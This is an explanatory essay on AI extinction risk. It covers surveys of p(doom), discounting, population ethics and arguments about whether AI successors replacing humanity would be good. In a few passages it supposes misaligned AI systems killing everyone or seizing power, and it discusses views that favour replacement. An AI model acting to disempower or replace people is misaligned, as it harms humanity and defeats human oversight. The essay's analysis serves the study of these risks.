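Most Americans say they take the danger from AI seriously. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Earlier that month, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Many Americans were already worried before AI company staff gave their warnings in September. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

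The YouGov and Politico answers don't include a date, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 50,000 years could answer the same way as someone who expects it by 2036.

The news site Cybernews ran the newest survey of AI researchers in October 2026. Over four in ten of the 103 researchers surveyed gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The research group AI Impacts runs a much larger survey of people who publish in leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, which dates from December 2024 and was published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment",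 and the mean was 18.3%.

A year earlier, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer to this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median doubled between the two surveys but the mean hardly moved, so the change may only reflect a modest shift between two popular round numbers. The spread of answers matters more than this change. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that the middle half of the 2024 answers runs from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

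These figures call for caution. Only about a tenth of the researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the question. When a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else day to day.

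Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. People who spend an evening on AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most.

The lowest figures come from a panel of forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert on the panel puts the chance of this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%. Extinction would nearly always pass the 10% threshold,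 so these experts should consider it even less likely. Unlike the AI Impacts question, however, this survey's question excludes an AI takeover that keeps people alive.

The same survey gives a reason to doubt that the public's answers are carefully considered probabilities. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 70%. Anything that destroyed humanity would also kill 50 people, so it would be strange for the public to think that AI will probably destroy humanity but probably won't cause the smaller disaster, even though the samples differed and the YouGov question gave no date. Many people who tell a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity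 may just mean that it frightens them.

Even a perfect forecast for 2100 would say little about how long humanity will last, which depends mostly on the risk in later centuries.

### Assuming a long future and caring about it

What people do might seem better evidence than what they say. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, though that figure is extremely uncertain. Economists who model whole economies typically use about 5%. At 33%, a benefit ten years away counts for about 6% of the same benefit today. At 5%, it counts for 61%, but a benefit a century away counts for less than 1%.

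If these rates reflected only the chance of extinction, the people in the experiments would expect humanity to last about three more years, and the people in the models about twenty. Hardly anyone expects extinction that soon. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of extinction in the next hundred years. That risk reduces the weight of a benefit in 2126 to 90%, while a 5% discount rate reduces it to under 1%, so nearly all of the discounting must come from something else. People don't expect to be alive by then, or they want things soon, or they care less about strangers.

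A person can be sure that humanity will last a billion years and still be unwilling to give up any money for people born after 2100. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, reports a consensus among environmental economists and psychologists that people heavily discount what happens to future generations, and he takes climate change as a sign of this. However, psychologists have also found that many people become more concerned about later generations as they grow older.

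The behavior of institutions is no easier to interpret. A government that faces an election in four years and a company that reports its profits every quarter have reasons to prefer early results, whatever their leaders believe about extinction. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles asks how people can fear a technology and still use it. But one person giving up chatbots would barely reduce the risk, so even someone certain of doom might keep using them.

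### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner offer two reasons why people might do too little about extinction. People may dismiss the danger because nothing like it has happened before, and if they are wrong, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Someone who dismisses the danger for lack of precedent assumes a longer future than the risks justify.

The second reason applies to people who accept the danger. It makes them impatient, because a benefit due in twenty years is worth less if nobody may be alive to enjoy it. In Growiec and Prettner's model, M is the yearly risk of human extinction, m is each person's yearly risk of dying from other causes, and b is the birth rate. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as about themselves gives next year the weight

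(1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

compared with this year. If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors multiply to 1 and only 1 − M remains. Children make up for a person's own death, since someone in the family will still enjoy the benefit, but they don't make up for extinction, which kills the children too. A purely selfish person drops the factor for births and treats both risks alike.

Suppose m is 1.25%, which gives an average life of about 80 years, and M is 0.05%, roughly the standard example's 5% per century. The selfish person discounts the future by 1.3% a year, almost entirely because of the risk of their own death. The person who cares about descendants discounts it by 0.05% a year, entirely because of the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

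The logic is sound, but the effect is small at the levels of risk that most researchers report. Accepting a 10% risk over the next century lowers the weight of a benefit in twenty years by about 2%. It also gives people a reason to spend money on lowering the risk, which they wouldn't have if they put it at zero. Impatience becomes important only if the danger is both severe and near. Alex Turner puts the chance of extinction within ten years at one in three. If that risk continued, the same benefit would lose more than half its weight.

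Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, that people may support a measure if they believe it will lower the risk. This is a very large exception, because hardly anyone would pay for a safety measure they expected to fail. Growiec and Prettner themselves find in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) that an imaginary planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI.

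Growiec and Prettner have less support for the first reason. They suggest that people have a deeply rooted inclination to deny dangers that have never visibly occurred, but their paper is a mathematical model and doesn't test this. The polls don't fit this idea well, since 63% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Governments may well act as if the risk were zero, as Growiec and Prettner say, but a government that accepted the risk and doubted it could do anything about it would act much the same way.

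Of the two reasons, only dismissing a real danger is an error, and it makes the assumed future too long. The other, giving less weight to years that humanity may not reach, is what the formula for the expected value of the future does with P(t).

### Do present projects depend on later generations?

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks people care about the future far more than their behavior suggests. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the people who live after us, he observes that nobody treats it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will die fairly soon. He compares this with P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have children and lose interest in many ordinary activities. Scheffler infers that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. If he is right, much of what people do already assumes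 that others will follow them.

Hiller objects that the novel's characters face two losses, their own deaths and the absence of anyone to succeed them, so we can't tell from their despair which loss is worse. He imagines a traveller crossing a desert with only apples and oranges to eat and drink. She can lose the apples without much harm, but if she then loses the oranges too, she dies. This doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples, because she could have lost them in the other order.

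A fair test would compare our actual situation with one in which the present generation lives on indefinitely but has no successors. Hiller suspects that many people would choose the second, though he admits this is a guess and calls for surveys. He also notes that some of the horror may come from disappointed expectations. Someone who has spent their life looking for a cure for cancer, for example, would despair on learning that everyone will die soon anyway. Scheffler had considered this explanation and found it implausible that it accounts for all of the horror.

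Hiller's objection defeats the claim that we value future people more than ourselves. It is less effective against the weaker claim that many projects would lose their point if nobody came after us, although the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that people could still find value in their lives. But these projects don't need a very long future. A cancer researcher needs patients in 2080, and perhaps in 2200, but could reasonably do the same work while believing humanity will die out in the year 3000.

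People can plan as if humanity will survive without overestimating its chances. If there is a 5% chance that nobody will be alive to use a cure, medical research to find it loses 5% of its expected value, which is rarely a reason to stop.

### Errors in both directions

Both overestimates and underestimates are easier to find among people who do put numbers on the future. The table uses figures from earlier sections to show two errors of each kind, which vary in size.

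| Error | Example | Effect on the expected future |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a possible future for the expected one | Counting 10¹⁴ future lives that have a 1% chance, when the alternative is 30 billion | About 100 times too large |
| Treating several favourable assumptions as certain | Five independent assumptions at 75% each, with little value if any of them fails | About 4 times too large |
| Ignoring everything after 2100 | A steady risk of 5% per century | About 25 times too small |
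| Extending today's risk for ever | A risk of 5% for two centuries that then falls to 0.01% | About 475 times too small |

Correcting the second error can lead to the opposite error. If Rethink Priorities' five premises about aligned AI tend to be true or false together, the chance that all of them hold could be close to 75% instead of 24%. A sceptic who lists enough premises and treats them as independent can make the probability of almost any long future look negligible.

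Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within the 21st century. Someone who also stops counting losses at 2100 treats a catastrophe in 2090 as if it would take only ten years from humanity.

Extending today's risk forever is an error only if the risk will later fall, which is disputed. Until that dispute is settled, nobody can tell which estimates assume too much future time and which assume too little.

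### What would show an overestimate?

Waiting won't do much to show whether people overestimate the future they plan for. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to record that people expected too much, so only forecasts of extinction can ever be found wrong. Surviving a short period is also weak evidence against a high estimate of the risk. If someone thinks Turner's one-in-three chance of extinction within ten years and a rival estimate of 1% are equally likely to be right, humanity's survival to 2036 should lower their confidence in Turner's figure only from 50% to 40%.

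Forecasts of smaller events would be a better test. By 2031, researchers will be able to check how well experts, superforecasters and the public predicted AI accidents and losses from cybercrime, and put more trust in whichever group did best. But skill at predicting such events may not carry over to predicting extinction, and would carry over even less to predicting risks in the year 5000.

For now, we can judge whether people overestimate the future only by checking whether their estimates are consistent with their own assumptions. Someone who expects a 5% extinction risk in every century, for example, is overestimating the future if they multiply a one-percentage-point cut in this century's risk by 10¹⁶ lives. People can also underestimate the future. Someone who expects a risk of 5% per century, but sees a 1% chance that it is permanently 0.01%, leaves out most of the expected future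 implied by their own beliefs if they ignore that chance.

By this standard, nobody has shown that people *systematically* overestimate the future. Their errors would have to run mostly in one direction, and the polls, the discount rates and the table above don't have that pattern. A correct mean can also look like an overestimate, because it is often far longer than the future humanity will probably have. The doomsday argument would make nearly every long estimate too high, but only for people who accept its assumption that we are random samples. The charge of overestimation does hold against those who multiply a reduction in this century's risk by the largest population that physics allows, without arguing that humanity would survive the centuries in between.

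## Which future people count, and do later lives count for less?

Two people who agree about every probability can still disagree about which future lives count. One may think a happy life in the year 3000 would make the world better, while the other thinks that if nobody is born to live it, nobody has lost anything. They may also disagree about whether a life matters less simply because it comes later.

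Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that asks whose lives count and how to add them up. To compare its main views, suppose that extinction from AI would come soon, and that humanity can expect 10¹⁴ more lives if it survives this century. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley reach that figure by giving humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, with ten billion people in each century. They think it would be overconfident to be more than 99.9% sure that humanity won't last that long. Their estimate assumes some chance that extinction risk will fall very low. Because the 10¹⁴ is an expected number that already allows for later extinction, we can multiply it by the one percentage point in the standard example.

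### Adding up lives

On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being. Adding a good life increases that total, just as improving an existing life does, so the horizon extends to the last person who might ever live. The measure in the standard example is then worth a trillion future lives (0.01 × 10¹⁴) as well as 82 million present ones.

One objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Suppose lives are scored from 0, for a life just short of worth living, to 100, for an excellent one. Ten billion people at 100 total a trillion, while two trillion people at 1 total two trillion. The total view therefore ranks the second world higher, although nobody in it has a life worth much. Similarly, with a constant population, it ranks a million years of lives at 1 above 9,000 years of lives at 100. Some philosophers accept this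 conclusion, arguing that people are bad at imagining large numbers and that a life worth living is, by definition, good for the person who lives it.

The average view avoids the conclusion by ranking outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Suppose the 117 billion people born so far have averaged 30, and future people would average 60. If humanity died out now, the average would stay at 30. A trillion more people would raise it to about 57, and it could never exceed 60, however many people followed. At the present birth rate, a trillion births would take about 7,600 years, and later centuries would barely change the average. The measure raises the expected average by 0.3 points, whether the future holds 10¹⁴ lives or 10¹⁶.

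On the average view, the value of our survival oddly depends on how happy people were in the Stone Age. If Stone Age lives had averaged 60, as our descendants' lives would, those later lives would add nothing. Worse, the view implies that if everyone alive were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would improve the world.

Critical-level views add up value across lives, as the total view does, but they count each new life as its welfare minus some fixed level above zero. If the level is 20, a life at 60 adds 40, and the trillion lives in the standard example count for about two thirds as much as on the total view. A life at 1 subtracts 19, so adding a vast population of barely good lives is no longer an improvement. The horizon is as long as on the total view, but whether a long future is good or bad depends on where we set the level. With the level at 20, every extra century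 would make things worse if future lives averaged 15.

The drawback is that adding one person with a terrible life can count as better than adding many people with mildly good ones. A life at −100 subtracts 120, while a hundred lives at 15 subtract 500 in total. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people find compelling, so some drawback of this kind is unavoidable.

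All these results also depend on how good future lives will be. Parfit wrote late in life that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen (2023) replies in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that "might" is much weaker than "will". He also notes that our treatment of animals is a bad sign for how we would treat other kinds of minds.

### People who would exist anyway

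On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Greaves and colleagues describe this as caring about improving lives but not about creating good ones. The narrow version counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction prevents future people from existing, but it doesn't make them worse off, because they never exist. The horizon is the remaining lifetime of people already alive, and the measure is worth at most 82 million lives.

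Parfit's non-identity problem is the main difficulty for the narrow version. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A law that changes where people work also changes whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it.

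Parfit imagined a society that can either conserve its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people alive now live slightly better, and people two centuries later live much worse, though their lives are still worth living. Those later people can't complain that depletion harmed them, since they would never have been born if the society had conserved. Almost everyone thinks depletion is the worse choice, but on the narrow view nothing counts against it.

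The same problem arises in the standard example if the catastrophe would come in 2090. It would kill around ten billion people, of whom perhaps two billion would have been alive in 2026 and would by then be over 60. The other eight billion would never have existed if the government had adopted the measure, because the measure would have changed who was born. On a strict narrow view, their deaths are therefore no reason to adopt it, which is hard to believe.

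Wide person-affecting views avoid this result by comparing people in corresponding positions, even if they are not the same individuals. All ten billion victims then count, and the measure is worth about 100 million lives. Later generations still add nothing, because if humanity dies out there is nobody to compare them with. But if we have to choose between a free world and an oppressed one in the year 2500, with equal numbers of people in each, everyone in them counts. The wide view therefore has a short horizon for extinction and a very long one for the quality of life. (Some wide views also treat being brought into existence as a benefit, which makes them agree with the total view.)

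Greaves and colleagues argue that supporters of person-affecting views should still give priority to the far future, partly because AI systems might last indefinitely and make that future better or worse. This argument works for wide person-affecting views, but because of the non-identity problem, it works for narrow ones only if the lives at stake would be worse than no life at all.

Many people also accept the asymmetry, the view that we have a reason not to create bad lives but no reason to create good ones. This can make a long future bad rather than good. Suppose 1% of the 10¹⁴ future lives would be bad. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point then adds an expected ten billion bad lives, and the only benefit that counts against them is the expected 82 million present lives saved. Some supporters let good lives cancel out bad ones but add no further value, which makes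 a mostly good future neutral. Mogensen has argued elsewhere that the asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that people ought not to have children.

The table shows how much future people add to the measure's value on each view, assuming that the catastrophe would come soon and that future lives would average 60 years.

| View | What 10¹⁴ future lives add to the value of the measure |
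|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion lives |
| Critical level of 20 | The equivalent of about 670 billion lives |
| Average | 0.3 points on the average, and hardly more for a larger future |
| Narrow person-affecting | Nothing |
| Wide person-affecting | Nothing, unless existing counts as a benefit |
| Asymmetry, with 1% of lives bad | A cost of 10 billion bad lives, unless good lives can cancel them |

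Extinction might also be bad for reasons that have little to do with the number of lives. Mogensen describes the view that humanity, like a great work of art, is a valuable existing thing that people should conserve. On this view, extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths it involves, but a future a hundred times longer would not make that loss a hundred times greater.

### If people now alive live much longer

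If we count only people alive today, the horizon is usually under a century, but it could be much longer if some of them live for thousands of years. Suppose that sudden extinction would take 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save about 3.3 billion years of life in expectation. If there is also a 1% chance that technology will let everyone alive today live for another million years, each person's expected loss from extinction rises from 40 years to about 10,000, and the same reduction in risk would save about 250 times as many years.

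Few people would put the chance of living a million years as high as 1%, and the result is roughly proportional to that chance. It's also unclear whether a person who lived that long would still be the same person in the way that matters. Parfit thought that what matters in survival comes in degrees, so a being with none of my memories or aims might be more like my descendant than like me.

Life extension also gives people who hold a narrow view a reason to want advanced AI sooner. Around 60 million people die each year, and those who die during a delay could miss the chance of a much longer life. Bostrom has modelled this trade-off for AI. On the total view, a few years' delay matters very little compared with even a small change in the chance of a vast future.

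### Digital minds as future people

The largest estimates of the future population depend on digital minds. Leaving them out would cut Newberry's estimate of 10⁴⁵ lives for the Milky Way by a factor of a billion, whereas giving them a 10% chance of mattering morally as much as humans would cut the expected number only by a factor of ten.

Mogensen reports that many philosophers think a being matters morally if and only if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Others think consciousness is enough, even without good or bad feelings, or that having preferences is enough, even without consciousness. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mogensen presents arguments that AI systems might deserve moral consideration even if they experience nothing. Philosophers also disagree about whether equal pains always count equally or some beings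 have a higher moral status than others.

If digital minds do matter, they could also live better than we do. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) argue that digital minds might gain far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They describe several ways this could happen, including through a large population, and think that having several makes it more likely that at least one will occur.

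This possibility changes what an AI catastrophe would destroy. After an asteroid kills everyone, nobody is left to build a civilisation. After an AI system kills everyone, other AI systems might carry on. On the total view, the future part of the benefit in the standard example is therefore

0.01 × (value of the human future − value of the AI future)

If the AI systems' future has a 20% chance of being as good as ours and an 80% chance of having no value, the measure is worth 800 billion future lives instead of a trillion. If their future would certainly be as good as ours, the measure is worth only the 82 million present lives, even to someone who counts every future life.

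Bostrom counts any intelligent life that originates on Earth as humanity, so a world run by AI systems might not count as human extinction under his definition. Mogensen thinks the right definition depends on why we care about survival. He gives the example of billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains and with psychologies much like ours, which many people would not regard as extinction. People who want to conserve what exists will care how closely our successors resemble us, while people who care about what values govern the future could accept very alien successors if they became alien for good reasons. AI systems that took power by killing everyone would probably be unacceptable to both groups.

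### Should we want to be replaced?

*AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea that AI successors might be a desirable replacement for humanity to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* gives a careful argument for it. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, but without human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. He doesn't try to prove that such minds would be conscious.

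Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves slightly by making future generations much worse off, even if our choice also changes who those generations are. Shiller argues that we should then also accept a duty to make future generations much better off when this takes only a small sacrifice from us. Any large choice changes who will exist, so we are choosing between a group with better lives and a group with worse ones, rather than changing the well-being of particular people. It is hard to justify a duty to avoid the worse group without a duty to prefer the better one. Resources are limited, and he concludes that if they would support better artificial lives than human ones, we should let humanity die out and use them for our artificial successors.

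He rules out force. Under his proposal, humanity would end because people had fewer children or none, and the last humans would have artificial companions. He calls this the "good and decent thing" to do but leaves open whether it is a duty. His argument does not support letting an AI system kill everyone, because that would do enormous harm to living people.

A simple total view draws this line less firmly. If both futures would contain about 10¹⁴ lives, 8.2 billion deaths are less than 0.01% of the total, so an AI future only 0.01% better than the human one would outweigh them. In *Suicidal Compassion*, AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it. Hendrycks thinks replacing humanity is tempting to utilitarians because they judge actions by the total well-being produced.

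*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) argues that if digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy than people, a utilitarian seems bound to prefer them. It compares a billion people who have joyful lives with a hundred trillion AI systems whose lives are barely worth living. The AI world has more total well-being as long as each AI life contains more than a hundred-thousandth of the well-being in a human one. The paper adds that replacement need not be violent, since people might stand by while economic competition gradually erodes human influence.

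Hendrycks proposes that each agent or community should weigh every being's well-being by its connectedness to them:

S = Σ c × w

Here w is a being's well-being and c, between 0 and 1, is how much it carries of the agent's own pattern of memories, values and relationships. A complete egoist gives everyone else a c of 0, while a utilitarian gives every sentient being a c of 1. In the version he favours, beings that carry the same information split the weight for it. If one AI system carries information that makes up 1% of a community's pattern, it gets a weight of 1%. If a hundred trillion systems carry that information, they share the 1%. Adding more systems therefore adds value only if they carry something distinctive or are better off, so a head-count such as 10⁴⁵ matters far less.

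Commenters in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion of Hendrycks's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AI systems might be incapable of well-being, might suffer, or might fail to build a flourishing world. They also argued that someone who wants a happy AI civilisation still has to solve alignment, since a misaligned system would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's well-being. Another commenter replied that such a system might still look after its own well-being very effectively. One person complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too.

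It is normal in ethics to reject a principle because of its consequences, as Parfit does in arguing against the narrow view. But such an argument is only as strong as our confidence that the consequences are wrong, and people are poor judges of conclusions that threaten their own position. Hendrycks's alternative also has awkward consequences. One commenter says that a table in Hendrycks's paper gives a family dog about three quarters of the weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. And on Hendrycks's own account, a powerful AI system with only weak ties to people would lose nothing of itself by destroying them.

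His criticism succeeds against anyone who would trade humanity for a slightly larger sum of well-being. It is weaker against utilitarians who doubt that the sum would be larger, which is a reasonable doubt while nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything. Philosophy can't settle the factual question of whether people at AI companies think the way he fears.

### What a discount rate contains

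Even people who agree on who counts may give later lives less weight. Economists usually describe this with a rule named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

The rate r is how much less an extra unit of consumption counts for each year it lies in the future. The growth rate g is how fast consumption per person rises, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The remaining term, δ, is the discount on well-being itself. It combines the yearly risk of extinction with pure time preference, which means giving well-being less weight only because it comes later.

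Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, so that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. People in 2126 will be about seven times as rich as we are, so an extra pound will do them about a seventh as much good. This is a sound reason to discount money, but Greaves and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply to joy and suffering, because being richer doesn't make a pain milder. If growth makes lives better, a life lost in 2126 is a greater loss than one lost today. Official discount rates often include this adjustment for growth, and it would be a mistake to apply them unchanged to lives.

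This leaves extinction risk and pure time preference. The table gives the weight that a life keeps at three rates of pure time preference.

| Rate per year | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 1.6 × 10⁴³ |
| 2% | 14% | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 10⁸⁶ |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, 10³⁰ lives lived 10,000 years from now would together count for less than one life today. Newberry thinks the Solar System could support that many digital and human lives. An endless future with a constant population counts for as much as 100 years without discounting if the rate is 1%, 50 years if it is 2% and 1,000 years if it is 0.1%. If the population stays at 8.2 billion and each life lasts a century, the measure in the standard example counts for 82 million lives at 1%, 41 million at 2% and 820 million at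 0.1%. These figures include the remaining lives of people now alive.

The far future can still count for a lot if the discount rate is very low. Suppose humanity fills the Solar System after 10,000 years and then supports Newberry's 10¹⁹ lives per century. The lives from then on would count for as much as about 5 × 10¹⁵ present lives at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, but for practically nothing at 1%.

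### Does it matter when a life takes place?

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that, considered impartially, the value of someone's happiness can't depend on when they live. Ramsey agreed, and in the 1928 paper on saving that introduced the rule, he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Parfit compared time with distance. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later, he argued, the delay doesn't make the injury less serious, just as distance wouldn't if the wood were a hundred miles away.

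Greaves and colleagues ask us to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences. They think we clearly should save the two. But at any rate of pure time preference above about 0.8% a year, saving the one counts as better.

However, impartiality between generations may require the present one to give up most of its income if investment makes later generations richer and there are very many of them. Ramsey found that his rule required much more saving than anyone would normally suggest. The economist Kenneth Arrow took such results as a reason to let each generation give more weight to itself than to later ones.

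We can limit these sacrifices without deciding that later lives are worth less. Someone may be allowed to keep most of their income while accepting that a stranger's pain is as bad as their own. Greaves and colleagues rely on a modest principle, that we must do what has the best effects when those effects are far better and the extra sacrifice is small. In their example, we have a duty to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, but not to fetch a child's football.

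A more direct argument for discounting is that people owe more to those close to them. Parents may save their own child before two strangers, and most people care more about their grandchildren than about people in the year 3000. Hendrycks builds this partiality into his theory through connectedness, which tends to fade with time because information degrades as people and machines pass it on. He therefore thinks an agent needs no separate discount rate.

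These relationships justify some extra concern for nearer generations, but not a constant yearly discount rate. Our ties weaken over the first few generations and change little after that. A person born in 4026 is hardly more of a stranger to us than one born in 3026, yet at 1% a year the later life counts for about 1/21,000 as much. Parfit also doubted that special ties could excuse doing grave harm to strangers, and a generation that takes a risk that could kill the next is closer to doing that.

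The result depends heavily on whether our concern for future lives levels off or keeps shrinking the further away they are. If every distant life gets 1% of the weight of a present one, however far away it is, the 10¹⁴ future lives count as 10¹², and the measure is worth ten billion lives, about 120 times the 82 million present ones. A discount rate of 1% a year would remove nearly all of that value. The case for partiality supports something like the fixed 1% weight much better than it supports a yearly discount rate.

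### Counting extinction risk twice

The P(t) term in the formula for the expected value of the future already accounts for the chance that humanity dies out. An estimate that combines P(t) with a discount rate that includes extinction risk counts that risk twice.

With a steady extinction risk of 5% per century, the expected future is 19 centuries. Discounting each century by a further 5% for extinction counts that risk twice. It cuts the total to about nine centuries and makes the measure in the standard example seem to be worth about 10 years instead of 20. Applying the Stern Review's discount rate of 0.1% a year, which stands for extinction risk, to the 10¹⁴ expected lives estimated by Greaves and colleagues would be the same mistake.

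An economist can account for extinction risk in the discount rate instead of in P(t), but the rate must then change when the risk does. If the economist uses 5% per century both with and without the measure, the measure will appear worthless, even though it lowers the risk that the rate represents. The economist gets the right answer, 20 years, by using 4% for this century and 5% for each later century.

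## How far ahead do choices about AI still make a difference?

If humanity avoids a catastrophe this century, it may have billions of years ahead of it. But we can credit a decision made today only with the part of that future that it changes. Suppose a law prevents AI from killing everyone in 2040, but a pandemic kills everyone in 2300. The law has gained humanity 260 years, even if the Earth stays habitable for much longer.

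### Events that cancel a difference

Tarsney builds a model to test whether such differences last long enough to outweigh what people could achieve in the near term. He compares two ways for a charity to spend $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries, which he expects to add 10,000 years of healthy life. The other reduces existential risk, and its value comes from slightly raising the chance that civilisation will still exist in a thousand years (the year 3022 in his paper).

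After that date, two things could cancel the difference. Humanity might die out anyway. Or, if humanity had already died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, so that a civilisation would exist whether or not humanity had survived. Tarsney gives these events a constant combined rate of r per year, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the difference has an even chance of lasting more than about 6,900 years.

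If people never settle other stars, and civilisation produces the same value v every year, reducing the risk is worth about

p × v / r

where p is how much the $1 million raises the chance of surviving until 3022. (Tarsney also ends the calculation after 500 million years because of the Sun, which matters only if r is tiny.) If people do settle other stars, the value is

p × ∫ [v + w × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

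where n(t) is the number of stars they have settled by time t, which grows roughly with the cube of time, and w is the value that each star adds per year.

The rate r therefore matters much more with space settlement than without it. If people stay on Earth, a rate ten times lower makes the spending ten times as valuable. If they spread through space, the effect of the spending also lasts ten times as long, and by then civilisation can be ten times as wide in each direction and fill a thousand times the volume. The value can then rise by a factor of 10,000.

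Tarsney chooses most of his numbers to disfavor the long-run option. He assumes that Earth supports six billion people, that each settled star supports 300 million, and that settlers set out in 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light. He also assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p, the resulting increase in the chance of survival, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

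The table shows his results, with the public health programmes counted as 1.

| Rate of cancelling events per year | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if people settle other stars | Time for 99% of the value with settlement to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 | 1 million years |
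| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion | 1 billion years |

In Tarsney's model, if humanity settles space, reducing existential risk does more expected good than public health spending as long as events that would cancel its long-run effect occur at a rate below 0.000135 a year, or about 1 in 7,400. Without space settlement, the rate must be below 0.000000012 a year, or about 1 in 83 million. Tarsney notes that the yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may by itself be higher than that.

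These thresholds depend heavily on p. Tarsney mentions a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point, which would make p five million times larger. Reducing the risk would then be better than public health work at any rate below 6% a year, even without space settlement, and Tarsney is reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%. There is little evidence for either value of p. But if lowering the risk by one percentage point really took a thousand years of everyone's work, hardly anyone would recommend trying, so it is a weak objection that public health does better on that assumption.

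The standard example assumes a gain of one percentage point, so r is the main unknown. If that gain lasts until 3022 and the population stays at 8.2 billion, the measure's benefit after that date is about 8 billion lives if r is 1 in 10,000 a year, and 820 billion if r is 1 in a million a year.

Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to rely on a single estimate of r, since nobody knows its value. Suppose someone gives space settlement a 1-in-1,000 chance and, if it happens, gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. Reducing existential risk is then worth at least 47 times as much as public health, even though there is only a one-in-a-million chance that both conditions hold.

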